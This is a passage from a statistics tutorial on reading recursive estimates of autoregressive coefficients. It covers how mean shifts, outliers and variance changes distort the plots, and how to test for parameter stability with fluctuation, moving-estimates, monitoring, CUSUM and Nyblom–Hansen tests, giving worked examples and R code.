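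Two further checks help identify a mean shift. In a true AR(1) with φ = 0.65, the autocorrelation between values five periods apart is 0.65⁵ = 0.12. In the shifted series at observation 200, it is about 0.50 and stays there at longer lags. The analyst can also plot the estimated long-run mean, ĉ/(1−φ̂). If the true mean rises from 2 to 4, the estimate moves from 2 to about 3 by observation 200. If φ changes but the mean does not, the estimate should stay near 2, although it becomes erratic when φ̂ is close to 1.

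The confusion affects forecasts. At observation 200, the fitted model has a mean of 3 and a coefficient of 0.65. When the series is at its new mean of 4, the model forecasts 3.65 for the next observation and 3.01 for ten steps ahead. The correct forecast is 4 in both cases. The inflated coefficient reduces the error at short horizons, since with the wrong mean and the correct coefficient of 0.3, the one-step forecast would be only 3.30.

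The bias also affects estimates of how long shocks last. In the example, 90% of a shock fades in about two periods, but the fitted coefficient implies that this takes more than five. *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) cites work by Levin and Piger showing that analysts who ignore structural breaks may overestimate the persistence of inflation. This matters to central banks, which want to know how quickly inflation returns to target after a shock.

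Perron (1989) similarly argued in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* that if a series fluctuates around a trend that breaks once, standard tests cannot reject a unit root, even though the effects of ordinary shocks fade. A change in slope is especially misleading because deviations from a single fitted trend line grow with the length of the sample, pushing the estimate towards 1. Perron found evidence against a unit root in postwar US output after allowing the trend to change at the first oil-price shock, as *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit Root and Trend Break Hypotheses* recounts. A high and rising estimate on a recursive plot is therefore weak evidence of a unit root until the analyst has considered a break in the mean or trend.

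### Gradual change and omitted variables

A coefficient that changes gradually produces almost the same plot as one that jumps. Suppose φ rises in a straight line from 0.5 to 0.8 over 200 observations. The weighted-average formula gives the path below, shown beside the path for a jump after observation 100.

| Observation | True φ, gradual rise | Estimate, gradual rise | Estimate, sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
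| 100 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The two paths differ most at observation 100, by 0.08. This is no larger than the standard error at that date, so a reader cannot reliably tell them apart from the plot. In both cases the final estimate is well below the current coefficient, which matters more to a forecaster than the shape of the change.

An omitted variable can produce a similar drift even when every coefficient is constant. In Dufour's formula from the opening section, the estimate centres on the true coefficient plus ψᵣδ, where δ is the effect of the missing variable and ψᵣ is the coefficient from regressing the missing variable on the included one.

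With the mean shift, for example, the missing variable is a step that equals 0 before the shift and 1 after it. With φ = 0.3 and a shift of 2, its coefficient in the autoregression is 2 × (1 − 0.3) = 1.4. Regressing the step on the previous value gives a slope of 0.25 when the shift is halfway through the sample. The estimate of φ is then 0.3 + 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.65, as before. Adding the step to the model removes the bias.

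Other omitted variables are harder to detect. Suppose the true model is

yₜ = 0.5yₜ₋₁ + zₜ + εₜ

where εₜ has variance 1. The variable zₜ is zero for the first 100 observations and then follows its own AR(1), with a coefficient of 0.8 and a variance of 1. An analyst who leaves out zₜ will find a coefficient of 0.5 in the early data and 0.8 in the later data. The later value is higher because the covariance between zₜ and yₜ₋₁ is 1.33 and the variance of yₜ₋₁ is 4.44, so ψ = 1.33/4.44 = 0.3.

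Testing the later residuals for autocorrelation would not help in this example because, with normal errors, the series behaves exactly like an AR(1) with φ = 0.8 and an error variance of 1.6 once it has settled into the new regime. No test that uses only y could tell the two explanations apart; that would require data on z. Dufour's claim that structural change can always be redescribed as an omitted variable is literally true here. For a forecaster who will never observe z, the two descriptions lead to the same forecasts while the new regime lasts.

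A missing lag biases the estimate but does not, on its own, make it drift in a long sample. In the earlier example of an AR(2) with coefficients 0.5 and 0.3, an AR(1) estimate settles near 0.71 rather than 0.5, and stays there because the correlation between neighbouring values is constant. If the second coefficient then fell to 0.1, the AR(1) estimate would drift towards 0.5/(1 − 0.1) = 0.56. The plot would appear to show a change in the first coefficient, although only the second had changed. Before interpreting such a drift, the analyst should refit the model with an extra lag and see which coefficient moves.

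### Outliers

One wrong value can move the estimate abruptly. In the earlier example of a recording error of 10 units, with φ = 0.9 and σ = 1, suppose the error occurs at observation 101. The wrong value is first the one being predicted, and it moves the estimate up or down by about 0.04. At observation 102 it is used to predict the next value, and the estimate drops to about 0.76 on average, as calculated earlier. The estimate recovers only as correct observations accumulate, reaching 0.82 at observation 200 and 0.86 at 400. A reader who overlooked the drop could mistake the recovery for a gradual rise in persistence.

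After a genuine shock of the same size, by contrast, the squared deviations add 100/(1 − 0.9²) = 526 to the denominator as the series returns to its mean, as much as the preceding 100 observations together. The estimate may jump when the shock arrives, but afterwards it responds less to new data.

The next few forecast errors help separate these cases from a mean shift. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) shows that the first one-step error after a jump in level averages the full size of the jump. Later errors average a constant fraction of it (1−φ in an AR(1)). The table gives the average errors for events of size 5 when φ = 0.5 and the forecaster keeps the old coefficients.

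| Event | First error | Second error | Later errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shock | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recording error in one value | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Immediate jump in level | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rise in the constant that raises the mean by 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

This check works less well for persistent series. With φ = 0.9, a jump in level would produce an error of 5, then errors of 0.5 at each later date. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, this pattern is easy to confuse with a single large shock. Refitting the model without the suspect observation is a useful second check. The analyst must drop every row that contains the value, which means two rows in an AR(1) and p+1 in an AR(p). The section on forecasting discusses the extreme observations of the COVID-19 pandemic, which need separate treatment.

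### A change in error variance only

A change in σ² affects how much the path of estimates moves, but not the coefficient that least squares estimates. Suppose φ stays at 0.5 and the standard deviation of the errors doubles after observation 100. The variance of the series quadruples, so by observation 200 the later half of the sample has 80% of the weight, and the estimate can move almost as if estimation had restarted after observation 100.

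The subtraction formula for the variance of the difference assumes a constant error variance, so it fails here. It gives a standard error of 0.061 for the change between observations 100 and 200, but the true value is 0.098. A 5% test using this standard error would wrongly find a change in φ about 22% of the time. Subtracting the squares of robust standard errors from the two dates does not solve the problem, because the covariance between the estimates no longer equals the variance of the later one.

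If the standard deviation halves instead, the early data keep 80% of the weight. The true standard error of the change is then only 0.024, and the path looks very steady.

A plot of the squared recursive residuals usually reveals a large change in variance. A small rise is harder to interpret because a change in the coefficients also makes forecast errors larger. When φ jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, using the old coefficient raises the average squared error from 1 to about 1 + 0.3² × 2.78 = 1.25, so a jump of this size would not explain a fourfold rise.

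### Why a flat line can hide a change

Constant coefficients should produce a flat line late in a long sample, but a flat line may also mean that a change has had too little weight in the estimate to show. Suppose φ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after observation 180 of 200. The final estimate averages 0.78, less than half a standard error below the old coefficient. A forecast three steps ahead based on that estimate would retain 48% of the current deviation from the mean, instead of the correct 13%.

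Lower volatility can also hide a change. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after observation 100 and the standard deviation of the errors halves at the same point, the estimate reaches only 0.60 at observation 200, instead of the 0.70 it would reach if the standard deviation had not changed. A large shock before the break has a similar effect because it makes the denominator larger. In each of these cases, a rolling window or a backward recursion gives the recent data more influence.

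Changes in several coefficients can also cancel out. Dufour notes that some patterns of change leave every forecast error with an average of zero, so the recursive estimates do not drift. Dufour considers this instability less troublesome because, within the sample, it neither biases the predictions nor increases their error variance. This is reasonable for a forecaster only as long as the changes continue to cancel out.

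### Standardised changes in the estimates

Changes late in the sample look small on an ordinary plot because each new observation has less influence. Dufour's standardised first differences, which appeared earlier for a model with one coefficient, remove this effect. For coefficient j at date t, the change in the estimate is the jth element of the gain multiplied by the forecast error. Dufour divides it by

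|jth element of the gain| × √(1 + xₜ′Pₜ₋₁xₜ)

The result has the same absolute value as the recursive residual and the same sign as the change in the estimate. If the parameters are constant, the standardised changes for each coefficient have the same distribution as the recursive residuals, though in an autoregression this too holds only approximately, in large samples.

Each coefficient has its own such series, but at any date the series all have the same absolute value and differ only in sign. A spike that appears in every panel is therefore a single large forecast error, and seeing it in every panel adds no evidence.

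Comparing the signs of the changes in φ̂ with those of the recursive residuals helps to distinguish a change in persistence from a mean shift. In an AR(1) with a constant, the standardised change in φ̂ equals the recursive residual when the previous value is above its average so far, and minus the residual when it is below. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the mean is known to be zero, the recursive residuals between observations 101 and 150 average zero, while the standardised changes average about 0.27, with a standard error of 0.14. After an upward mean shift, both tend to be positive, because the series spends most of its time above its old average.

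The change in the estimate is a more powerful measure of a change in φ than the average standardised change, because it gives more weight to dates when the series is far from its mean, and those dates are more informative about φ. Over the same 50 observations, the estimate rises by 0.15, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.9 for the average standardised change. The standardised changes are more useful for finding when the movement began and whether one observation caused it.

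Changes in the estimate can also reveal a coefficient that wanders without a consistent direction. Dufour shows that if the coefficient follows a random walk, neighbouring changes tend to have the same sign, even though their average over many possible paths is zero. If the coefficient is constant, the estimate still moves in smooth runs, but neighbouring changes should not tend to share a sign. Long runs of one sign in the standardised changes are therefore more suspicious than a smooth line on the original plot.

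### Patterns and the next check

Most patterns have several possible causes, so the table pairs each one with a check that can help to separate them.

| Pattern | Possible causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| φ̂ rises steeply at the start, then levels off | Small-sample bias; an early break | Simulate paths with constant φ; run the recursion backward |
| Slow drift in one direction | Sampling error; a sudden break; gradual change; an omitted variable or lag | Compare the change with its standard error; examine runs in the standardised changes; add the suspected variable or lag |
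| φ̂ rises quickly, peaks and slowly declines | A mean shift; a temporary rise in φ | Check autocorrelations at long lags and the signs of the recursive residuals; add a step to the model |
| φ̂ approaches 1 and stays there | A unit root; a break in the mean or trend | Allow for a break before testing for a unit root |
| One abrupt move, then a slow return | A recording error; an unusually large shock | Check the source data and the next few forecast errors; refit without the affected rows |
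| Larger movements late in the sample | Higher error variance; changing coefficients | Plot the squared recursive residuals; compare separate fits to the early and late data, with robust standard errors |
| Flat line | Constant coefficients; a recent break; lower volatility after a break; changes that cancel | Use a rolling window; run the recursion backward |
| The constant and φ̂ move in opposite directions | Errors in φ̂ that also affect the constant; a change in φ with the same mean; a mean shift | Plot ĉ/(1−φ̂) to see whether the long-run mean moves |

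## Testing whether the estimates moved more than chance allows

The limits in the previous section apply to two dates that the analyst chose in advance. Readers of a recursive plot usually look along the whole path instead and ask whether the largest movement is too large, which amounts to making many comparisons and keeping the most striking one.

### Repeated looks and overlapping bands

Statisticians have studied this problem closely in clinical trials, where investigators want to check the results as patients are treated. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe asked in 1969 how likely a nominally significant result is within the first 50 tests of accumulating data. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives figures for two equally effective treatments, a normally distributed response with known variance, and a 5% test after each equal batch of patients.

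| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests is 19% here, compared with 40% if the tests were independent, because each test reuses all the earlier data and so the results tend to agree. The chance still grows with the number of tests and approaches 100%.

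A pointwise 95% band on a recursive plot excludes the true value of a constant coefficient at one or more dates between observations 75 and 200 in about 18% of samples, even when the normal approximation is exact at every date.

Checking whether an early band overlaps a late one can miss a real change. With φ = 0.5, the bands at observations 100 and 200 separate only when the estimates differ by 0.29, while a test that allows for every date on the plot requires a difference of only 0.17 at observation 100.

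### The fluctuation test

Ploberger, Krämer and Kontrus (1989), in *A new test for structural stability in the linear regression model*, proposed a test for the whole path that doesn't require the analyst to name a break date. It compares each recursive estimate with the full-sample estimate. For one coefficient and a sample of T observations, the scaled gap at observation k is

(k/T) × |φ̂ₖ − φ̂_T| / (standard error of φ̂_T)

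The test statistic is the largest scaled gap over all dates. When the model has several coefficients, the analyst first standardises the vector of gaps to account for correlation between the estimates, then takes the maximum over both its elements and all dates.

The factor k/T prevents the noisy early estimates from dominating and gives the path a simple distribution when the coefficient is constant. In a long sample, kφ̂ₖ differs from kφ by a running total of random terms, one for each observation. Subtracting kφ̂_T removes a fraction k/T of the final total. The signed gap therefore behaves like a random walk minus the straight line joining its start to its end.

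The continuous version of this path is a Brownian bridge, so called because it is fixed at zero at both ends. At a fraction r of the way through the sample, its variance is r(1−r), which is largest in the middle. The probability that the largest distance from zero stays below x is known exactly. Hao and Inder (1995), in *A Modified Fluctuation Test for Structural Change*, give it for q coefficients as

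(1 − 2e^(−2x²) + 2e^(−8x²) − 2e^(−18x²) + …)^q

Solving this formula gives the critical values.

| Coefficients tested together | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.86 |

### A worked example

Take an AR(1) with 200 observations and a full-sample estimate of 0.5, whose standard error is √(0.75/200) = 0.0612. If the estimate at observation 100 was 0.62, the scaled gap at that date is

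(100/200) × 0.12/0.0612 = 0.98

At the midpoint, the Brownian bridge has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a scaled gap of 0.98 there is 1.96 standard deviations. An analyst who had chosen observation 100 in advance would be at the threshold for rejecting constancy at the 5% level. The 5% limit for the largest gap on the whole path is 1.36. If 0.98 is the largest scaled gap on the plot, its p-value is 0.29, meaning that a constant coefficient would produce a largest gap of at least 0.98 in 29% of samples.

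An estimate of 0.67 at observation 100 would give a scaled gap of 1.39 and a p-value of 0.04, so a test of φ alone would reject constancy. A test that also covers the constant would not reject constancy at the same estimate, because the limit is then 1.48. The analyst should therefore decide which coefficients to test before looking at the plot.

The gap needed for rejection depends heavily on the date. The table uses the same example and the limit of 1.36.

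| Observation | Gap needed | Gap in standard errors of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 2.7 |
| 150 | 0.11 | 3.1 |
| 180 | 0.09 | 4.5 |

The analyst can add these limits to the original plot as two curves around the final estimate, wide on the left and narrow on the right. The curves form a simultaneous boundary, meaning that if the coefficient is constant, the path of estimates crosses them at some point in only 5% of long samples.

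In R, the `efp` function from strucchange calculates the path. Here `d` holds the series, after subtracting its mean, and its first lag:

```r
re <- efp(y ~ lag1, data = d, type = "RE")
plot(re, functional = NULL)   # one panel per coefficient, with boundaries
sctest(re)                    # test statistic and p-value
```

Subtracting the mean first makes the panels easier to interpret. Otherwise, the standardisation mixes the constant and φ, so a panel labelled with one coefficient partly reflects the other.

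### Which changes the test detects

A sizeable break near the middle of the sample is usually easy to detect. In the earlier example, where φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after observation 100 of 200, the estimate is about 0.50 at the break and 0.70 at the end, and the scaled gap at the break averages about 2.0. But a test based on recursive estimates can't detect a change that has barely affected them. If φ instead falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after observation 180, the estimate moves by only 0.02 by the end of the sample, so the scaled gap averages about 0.4.

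Ploberger and colleagues report that the fluctuation test compares favourably with the CUSUM test, which adds up the recursive residuals, and with its version for squared residuals. The advantage over the CUSUM test matters for autoregressions. Hao and Inder note that the CUSUM test has only trivial power against small changes of certain types, so it rejects hardly more often than it would if nothing had changed. A change in φ that leaves the long-run mean alone is one of these types. The resulting forecast errors change sign as the series crosses its mean, so they cancel in a running sum but still move the estimate of φ.

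The fluctuation test is weaker near the ends of the sample. In Hao and Inder's simulations with 60 observations and a break in the constant, it detected 95% of breaks at the midpoint but only 38% of those that came 15% of the way through. A test for a single break at an unknown date detected 89% and 51%, respectively. These figures adjust for differences in the tests' false rejection rates. The regressors were a constant and a sine wave, so the results are only a rough guide for autoregressions.

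The same simulations show how well the critical values work in small samples. With constant coefficients and a nominal level of 5%, the test rejected in 11.1% of samples of 30 observations, 4.9% of samples of 60 and 3.8% of samples of 120. Hao and Inder's modified version, which also compares the full-sample estimate with estimates from the observations after each date, rejected in 6.2% of the samples of 30.

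### Persistent series

Kuan and Chen (1994), in *Implementing the fluctuation and moving-estimates tests in dynamic econometric models*, found that high autocorrelation in the data distorts the test's size (its false-rejection rate). In the dissertation *Tests for parameter constancy in dynamic and non-Gaussian models* (1994), Chen calls the distortion severe and proposes two modifications, which gave more accurate sizes in simulations.

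The modification in strucchange changes the scaling. The original statistic treats the first k observations as if they contained a fraction k/T of the information about φ. In a persistent series, the true fraction varies a lot, because the series may stay close to its mean for a long time and then make a large excursion. The modified statistic uses the sum of squares actually observed up to date k, so the scaled gap for one coefficient becomes

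√(k/T × share of the sum of squares up to k) × |φ̂ₖ − φ̂_T| / (standard error of φ̂_T)

For example, a full-sample estimate of 0.90 from 200 observations has a standard error of 0.031. If the estimate at observation 100 is 0.81, the original scaled gap is 1.46, which is large enough to reject constancy. But if the first 100 observations contain only 30% of the sum of squares, the early estimate is less precise than the original formula assumes, and the modified gap is 1.13, which is too small to reject constancy. According to Zeileis and colleagues, this rescaling improves the test's size when the regressors depend on each other, as neighbouring lags do.

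Rescaling doesn't remove the small-sample bias that makes recursive estimates climb. By the bias formula from the section on starting samples, the signed gap has an average of about

−(1+3φ)(1−k/T)/√(T(1−φ²))

instead of zero. With φ = 0.9 and 200 observations, this is −0.30 at the midpoint. Adding the drift to the Brownian bridge raises the probability of crossing the 5% boundary to about 13%. With φ = 0.5, the probability is about 6%. A rejection in a persistent series therefore needs support from simulated critical values, which the next section covers.

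The usual limiting distribution also fails for series with a unit root. Chen found that one of the modified versions then has a distribution similar to the usual one for stationary series, so it is the safer choice when φ̂ is close to 1. Chen also showed that the tests have no power when the errors have infinite variance and the analyst estimates the coefficients by least squares. Estimates that minimise absolute errors work better in that case.

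### Moving estimates

A temporary change can escape the fluctuation test because an expanding window averages it with everything that came before. Chu, Hornik and Kuan (1992), in *A Moving-Estimates Test for Parameter Stability and its Boundary-Crossing Probability*, replace the recursive estimates with estimates from a rolling window. If the window contains a fraction h of the sample, the scaled gap is

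h × |window estimate − full-sample estimate| / (standard error of the full-sample estimate)

The test statistic is again the largest value over all dates. Chu and colleagues suggest a window of half the sample, because shorter windows give noisier estimates and longer ones are more likely to mix regimes. The 5% critical value is then 1.51 for one coefficient and 1.63 for two. In the example with a full-sample estimate of 0.5, the test rejects constancy at the 5% level only if some window of 100 observations gives an estimate more than 0.185 away from 0.5. To run the test in R, the analyst sets `type = "ME"` and `h = 0.5` in `efp`.

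Which test is better depends on the number and position of the breaks. For a single break of size Δ after a fraction λ of the sample, the fluctuation statistic grows in proportion to λ(1−λ)Δ and the moving-estimates statistic in proportion to min(λ, 1−λ)Δ/2. At λ = 0.3, these are 0.21Δ and 0.15Δ. At the midpoint, both are 0.25Δ, but the fluctuation test still has the advantage because its critical value is lower.

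Now suppose the parameter changes 30% of the way through the sample and returns to its old value at 80%. One rolling window covers exactly the changed period, and its scaled gap grows in proportion to 0.25Δ. No recursive estimate uses data from the changed period alone, and the largest scaled gap among the recursive estimates grows in proportion to only 0.15Δ.

Chu and colleagues simulated both tests on 300 independent normal observations whose mean changed by 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows how often each test rejected constancy at the 10% level.

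| Change in the mean | Fluctuation test | Moving-estimates test |
|---|---|---|
| One break at 10% of the sample | 24% | 17% |
| One break at 30% | 83% | 63% |
| One break at 50% | 92% | 87% |
| Break at 30%, reversed at 50% | 31% | 42% |
| Break at 30%, reversed at 80% | 59% | 87% |

Chu, Hornik and Kuan (1995) prove in *The Moving-Estimates Test for Parameter Stability* that, in standard cases, their test is equivalent in large samples to a likelihood-ratio test against a temporary shift. Their test is therefore a good choice for a forecaster who suspects that a crisis or a policy changed the coefficients for a few years.

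The moving-estimates test has no power when a parameter alternates between two values and completes a full cycle in each window. Every window then contains the same mixture of high and low values, so all the window estimates have the same average. A different window length solves this problem, but trying several lengths and reporting the most significant result raises the false-positive rate, as repeated looks at the data do.

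The plot of the moving estimates can also show which coefficient changed. Zeileis and colleagues tested a three-coefficient model of monthly US consumption from 1986 to 2001. The paths crossed their boundaries for the constant and for the adjustment towards the long-run relationship between consumption and income, but not for income growth. The main shift ended in about 1991.

### Testing again whenever new data arrive

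Both tests assume that the sample is complete when the analyst runs them. A forecaster who updates a model each month may also want to test it each month. Rerunning a 5% test each time the sample grows doesn't keep the overall error rate at 5%, even if each test allows for every date in its sample.

Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996) point out in *Monitoring Structural Change* that repeating such tests indefinitely will signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running total of random errors eventually exceeds any fixed number of its own standard deviations, although this can take an extremely long time. A test that runs indefinitely therefore needs a limit that widens, in standard deviations, as the data accumulate.

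If the forecaster knows how many tests there will be, using a stricter significance level for each one is enough to control the overall level. For an overall level of 5% in a clinical trial, Pocock gives 1.58% for each of five equally spaced tests, 1.06% for each of ten and 0.75% for each of twenty. But forecasting models often stay in use for an indefinite period, so the number of tests isn't known in advance.

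Monitoring procedures avoid this problem. The forecaster begins with m observations for which the model is known to be stable, and compares each later estimate with the estimate from that history. One suitable boundary for a single coefficient signals a break at observation n when

|φ̂ₙ − φ̂ₘ| / (standard error of the difference) > √(7.78 + ln(n/(n−m)))

In large samples, this rule has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, however long monitoring continues. With 200 observations of history, the limit is 3.19 standard errors at observation 220, 2.91 at observation 400 and 2.83 at observation 1,000. The standard error of the difference grows faster than the limit falls, so when φ = 0.5 the difference needed for an alarm rises from 0.06 at observation 220 to 0.15 at observation 1,000.

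This protection makes late breaks slow to detect. If φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 right after the 200 observations of history, the estimate crosses the boundary about 30 observations later, ignoring sampling error. If the same change comes after observation 600, it takes about 300 observations, because the new data must outweigh 600 old observations instead of 200. A forecaster who starts a new history period every few years would detect late breaks sooner, but each restart adds a new 5% chance of a false alarm.

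Monitoring also requires a stable history. If the history contains a break, φ̂ₘ blends two regimes, and later estimates may cross the boundary even though nothing has changed since monitoring began. The analyst should therefore run the fluctuation test on the history first.

Hornik, Kleiber and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring Structural Change in Dynamic Econometric Models*, extended these procedures to monitor residuals as well as estimates, which gave more power against certain changes. They also rescaled the estimates, which improved the tests' size in small samples for models with lagged values, and introduced boundaries that are easier to compute. They applied the methods to German money demand and US labour productivity.

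### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval at every date, whereas a monitoring boundary gives only an alarm or no alarm. If the true parameter is constant, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain it. If two intervals don't overlap, no single value can lie in both, so the analyst can reject constancy at the 5% level. This overlap check is badly calibrated for pointwise bands, but here it is valid, though possibly conservative.

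Kutta and Shao (2026), in *Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization*, construct confidence sequences for many features of a stationary time series, including the coefficient of an AR(1). Reporting starts after a burn-in of m observations, which corresponds to the starting sample on a recursive plot. The simpler of their two versions needs only the recursive estimates. It measures how much they have fluctuated by

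Vₙ² = (1/n²) × [1²(φ̂₁ − φ̂ₙ)² + 2²(φ̂₂ − φ̂ₙ)² + … + n²(φ̂ₙ − φ̂ₙ)²]

These are the same gaps that the fluctuation test uses, now squared and averaged. The interval at observation n is

φ̂ₙ ± q × ln(e + ln(n/m)) × Vₙ/√n

where q is a critical value from simulations and e is about 2.718. The estimation error and Vₙ are both proportional to the unknown scale of the noise, which cancels when one is divided by the other. The analyst therefore doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise variance, which is hard to obtain when observations depend on each other. The logarithmic factor widens the intervals for repeated looks. It is 1 at the end of the burn-in and 1.61 when the sample is ten times as long.

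The other version also uses estimates from short blocks of data. It usually gives narrower intervals and allows a factor that grows more slowly, by 27% over the same range.

The stated coverage holds only as the burn-in becomes long, and the theory requires φ to be strictly between −1 and 1. A short burn-in or a highly persistent series can therefore make the early intervals unreliable. In the simpler version, a break also widens the interval, because the old estimates lie far from the new ones and increase Vₙ. The wider interval makes the break harder to detect.

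Other recent work relaxes some of these conditions. *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory* (2026) provides large-sample confidence sequences for dependent series that may be nonstationary. *Finite sample inference for generic autoregressive models* (2020) avoids large-sample approximations by using a ratio of two likelihoods. The numerator is the likelihood of the data when each one-step prediction uses the latest recursive estimate, and the denominator is the likelihood when every prediction uses a fixed candidate value φ₀.

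If φ₀ is the true value, this ratio does not tend to rise, and the probability that it ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%. The analyst keeps every candidate value for which the ratio has stayed below 20. If the errors are normal with known variance σ², this means rejecting φ₀ once its sum of squared forecast errors exceeds that of the recursive forecasts by more than 2σ² ln 20, or about 6σ².

The guarantee holds at every sample size and doesn't require φ to be below 1, but the analyst has to know the shape of the error distribution. The interval is also wider than a pointwise band. For 200 observations, with the comparison starting at the tenth, it extends a little over three standard errors on either side of the estimate, rather than about two.

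## Checking the result with other tests

The fluctuation test uses the path of recursive estimates directly. Other tests use the same data differently, so each detects some kinds of change better than others, and together they can help identify which parameter changed. But their published critical values need to be used with care, because the most popular of these tests rejects constancy far too often when a series is persistent.

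### CUSUM and CUSUM of squares

The CUSUM test adds up the recursive residuals. If the parameters are constant, positive and negative residuals tend to cancel. If the forecasts become persistently too low, most residuals are positive and the sum climbs. After j of the m recursive residuals, the statistic is

Wⱼ = (w₁ + … + wⱼ)/σ̂

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of all m residuals. The test rejects constancy at the 5% level if Wⱼ ever goes further from zero than 0.948√m(1 + 2j/m). An AR(1) with a constant and 200 observations has 197 recursive residuals, so this limit rises from about 13 at the start to 40 at the end.

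Suppose the coefficients of an AR(1) with mean μ change by Δc and Δφ. Until the estimates begin to adjust and the series moves to any new mean, the forecast errors average

Δc + μΔφ

The CUSUM test has useful power only if this average differs from zero. If μ = 2 and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while c stays at 1, the errors initially average 0.6 and the sum climbs. But if c falls to 0.4 at the same time, the mean stays at 2 and the errors average zero. Alt and colleagues found that the test's power depends crucially on the angle between the average regressors, here (1, μ), and the change in the coefficients, (Δc, Δφ). The two are at right angles when Δc + μΔφ = 0, as in the second case.

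The same article's proof that the ordinary CUSUM test keeps its significance level in long samples also covers Dufour's version, which fixes the lag coefficient at its full-sample estimate. *A New Test for Structural Change in Dynamic Models* (Inder and Kang, 1992) reports that the ordinary version performed much better than Dufour's in simulations by Alt and colleagues. In Inder and Kang's own simulations, with 31 or 59 observations and a lag coefficient of −0.5 or 0.5, the ordinary test at a nominal 5% level rejected constancy in 2% to 5% of samples with constant parameters. False alarms are therefore not its main weakness, at least at moderate persistence.

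The CUSUM test's main weakness is low power, even against a shift in the mean. Suppose the mean rises from 2 to 4 after observation 100 of 200, with φ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The forecast errors average 1 at first but shrink as the estimates adapt. By the end of the sample, Wⱼ averages about 44, barely above the limit of 40, with a standard deviation of about 13. With φ = 0.9, the errors average only 0.2 at first, so the average path of Wⱼ ends below 20 and stays well below the limit throughout.

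The test also dates breaks poorly. In the example with φ = 0.5, the average path crosses the limit about 75 observations after the shift. Inder and Kang placed a break about halfway through their samples and recorded when the sum first crossed its limit. With two of their three sets of regressors, it crossed on average 5 to 8 observations after the break in the shorter samples and 10 to 15 after it in the longer ones. Their alternative, which averages the forecast errors one to three steps ahead from each date, estimated the break date much more accurately.

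The CUSUM of squares test adds up the squared recursive residuals instead. After j residuals, the statistic is

(w₁² + … + wⱼ²)/(w₁² + … + wₘ²) − j/m

If the error variance is constant, the first j of the m squared residuals should contribute about j/m of their total, so the difference between their actual share and j/m should stay near zero. In a long sample with normal errors, the 5% limit for the largest difference is about 1.36√(2/m), or 0.14 with 197 residuals. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles halfway through, the first half contributes only a fifth of the total, and the difference reaches −0.3. A jump in φ from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the average squared error by at most a quarter, which gives a difference of only about −0.06, so the test would usually fail to detect it.

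Heavy-tailed errors can cause false alarms. The 2 in the limit assumes normal errors, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) is 3. In general, the 2 should be the kurtosis minus one. Errors from a Student's t distribution with 6 degrees of freedom have a kurtosis of 6, so the usual 5% limit would wrongly reject a constant variance in about 45% of long samples.

Hansen (1992) criticises CUSUM as essentially a test for instability in the intercept, and CUSUM of squares as a test for instability in the error variance. For an autoregression, "intercept" has to mean the level of the series, so a change in φ that also moves the mean can still affect the CUSUM test.

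### The Nyblom–Hansen test

The test that Hansen recommends instead builds on work by Jukka Nyblom and others. It requires only one fit, to the full sample. Least squares makes the products of each regressor and the residuals, xᵢₜeₜ, add up to zero over the whole sample. If coefficient i is constant, their running total Sᵢₜ should also stay fairly close to zero along the way. The statistic for one coefficient is the average squared running total, scaled by the size of the products:

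Lᵢ = (Sᵢ₁² + … + Sᵢₙ²)/(nVᵢ), where Vᵢ is the sum of the squared products

For the error variance, eₜ² − σ̂² takes the place of the product.

This statistic is closely related to the recursive plot. In a model with one coefficient, the running total up to date k equals the sum of squares of the regressor to k, multiplied by φ̂ₖ − φ̂_T. The Nyblom–Hansen test therefore averages the squares of the gaps between the recursive estimates and the final one, whereas the fluctuation test takes the largest gap. In the seven-value example from the section on computing the estimates, the running totals are 0.5, 1.125, 0.75, 0.75, 1.375 and 0, and the fifth is 7 × (0.571 − 0.375). The squares of the six totals add up to 4.53 and V is 3.06, so L = 4.53/(6 × 3.06) = 0.25.

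The 5% critical value for a single parameter is 0.47, which Hansen rounds to one-half as a rule of thumb. A joint test combines the evidence on all the parameters, allowing for their correlation. Its 5% critical value is 1.01 for an AR(1) with a constant, which has three parameters including the error variance, and 1.68 for an AR(4). When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.8 halfway through 200 observations with the mean unchanged, L for φ averages about 0.7, so the test on φ has a good chance of detecting a change that the CUSUM test would almost always miss.

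Hansen's test is most powerful against small, random wandering of the parameters, and it also has power against a single break at an unknown date. It does not estimate the date of the break, and its critical values do not apply to series with a unit root or trend.

Hansen's L test can have low power in realistic samples, as his own example shows. An AR(1) model for the growth of US output per head from 1889 to 1987 has an estimated φ of 0.36. Separate fits give −0.12 for 1889–1929, 0.60 for 1930–1947 and 0.05 for 1948–1987. This looks like a large change, but L for φ is only 0.19, which is not significant. The statistic for the error variance, 0.45, is significant at the 10% level.

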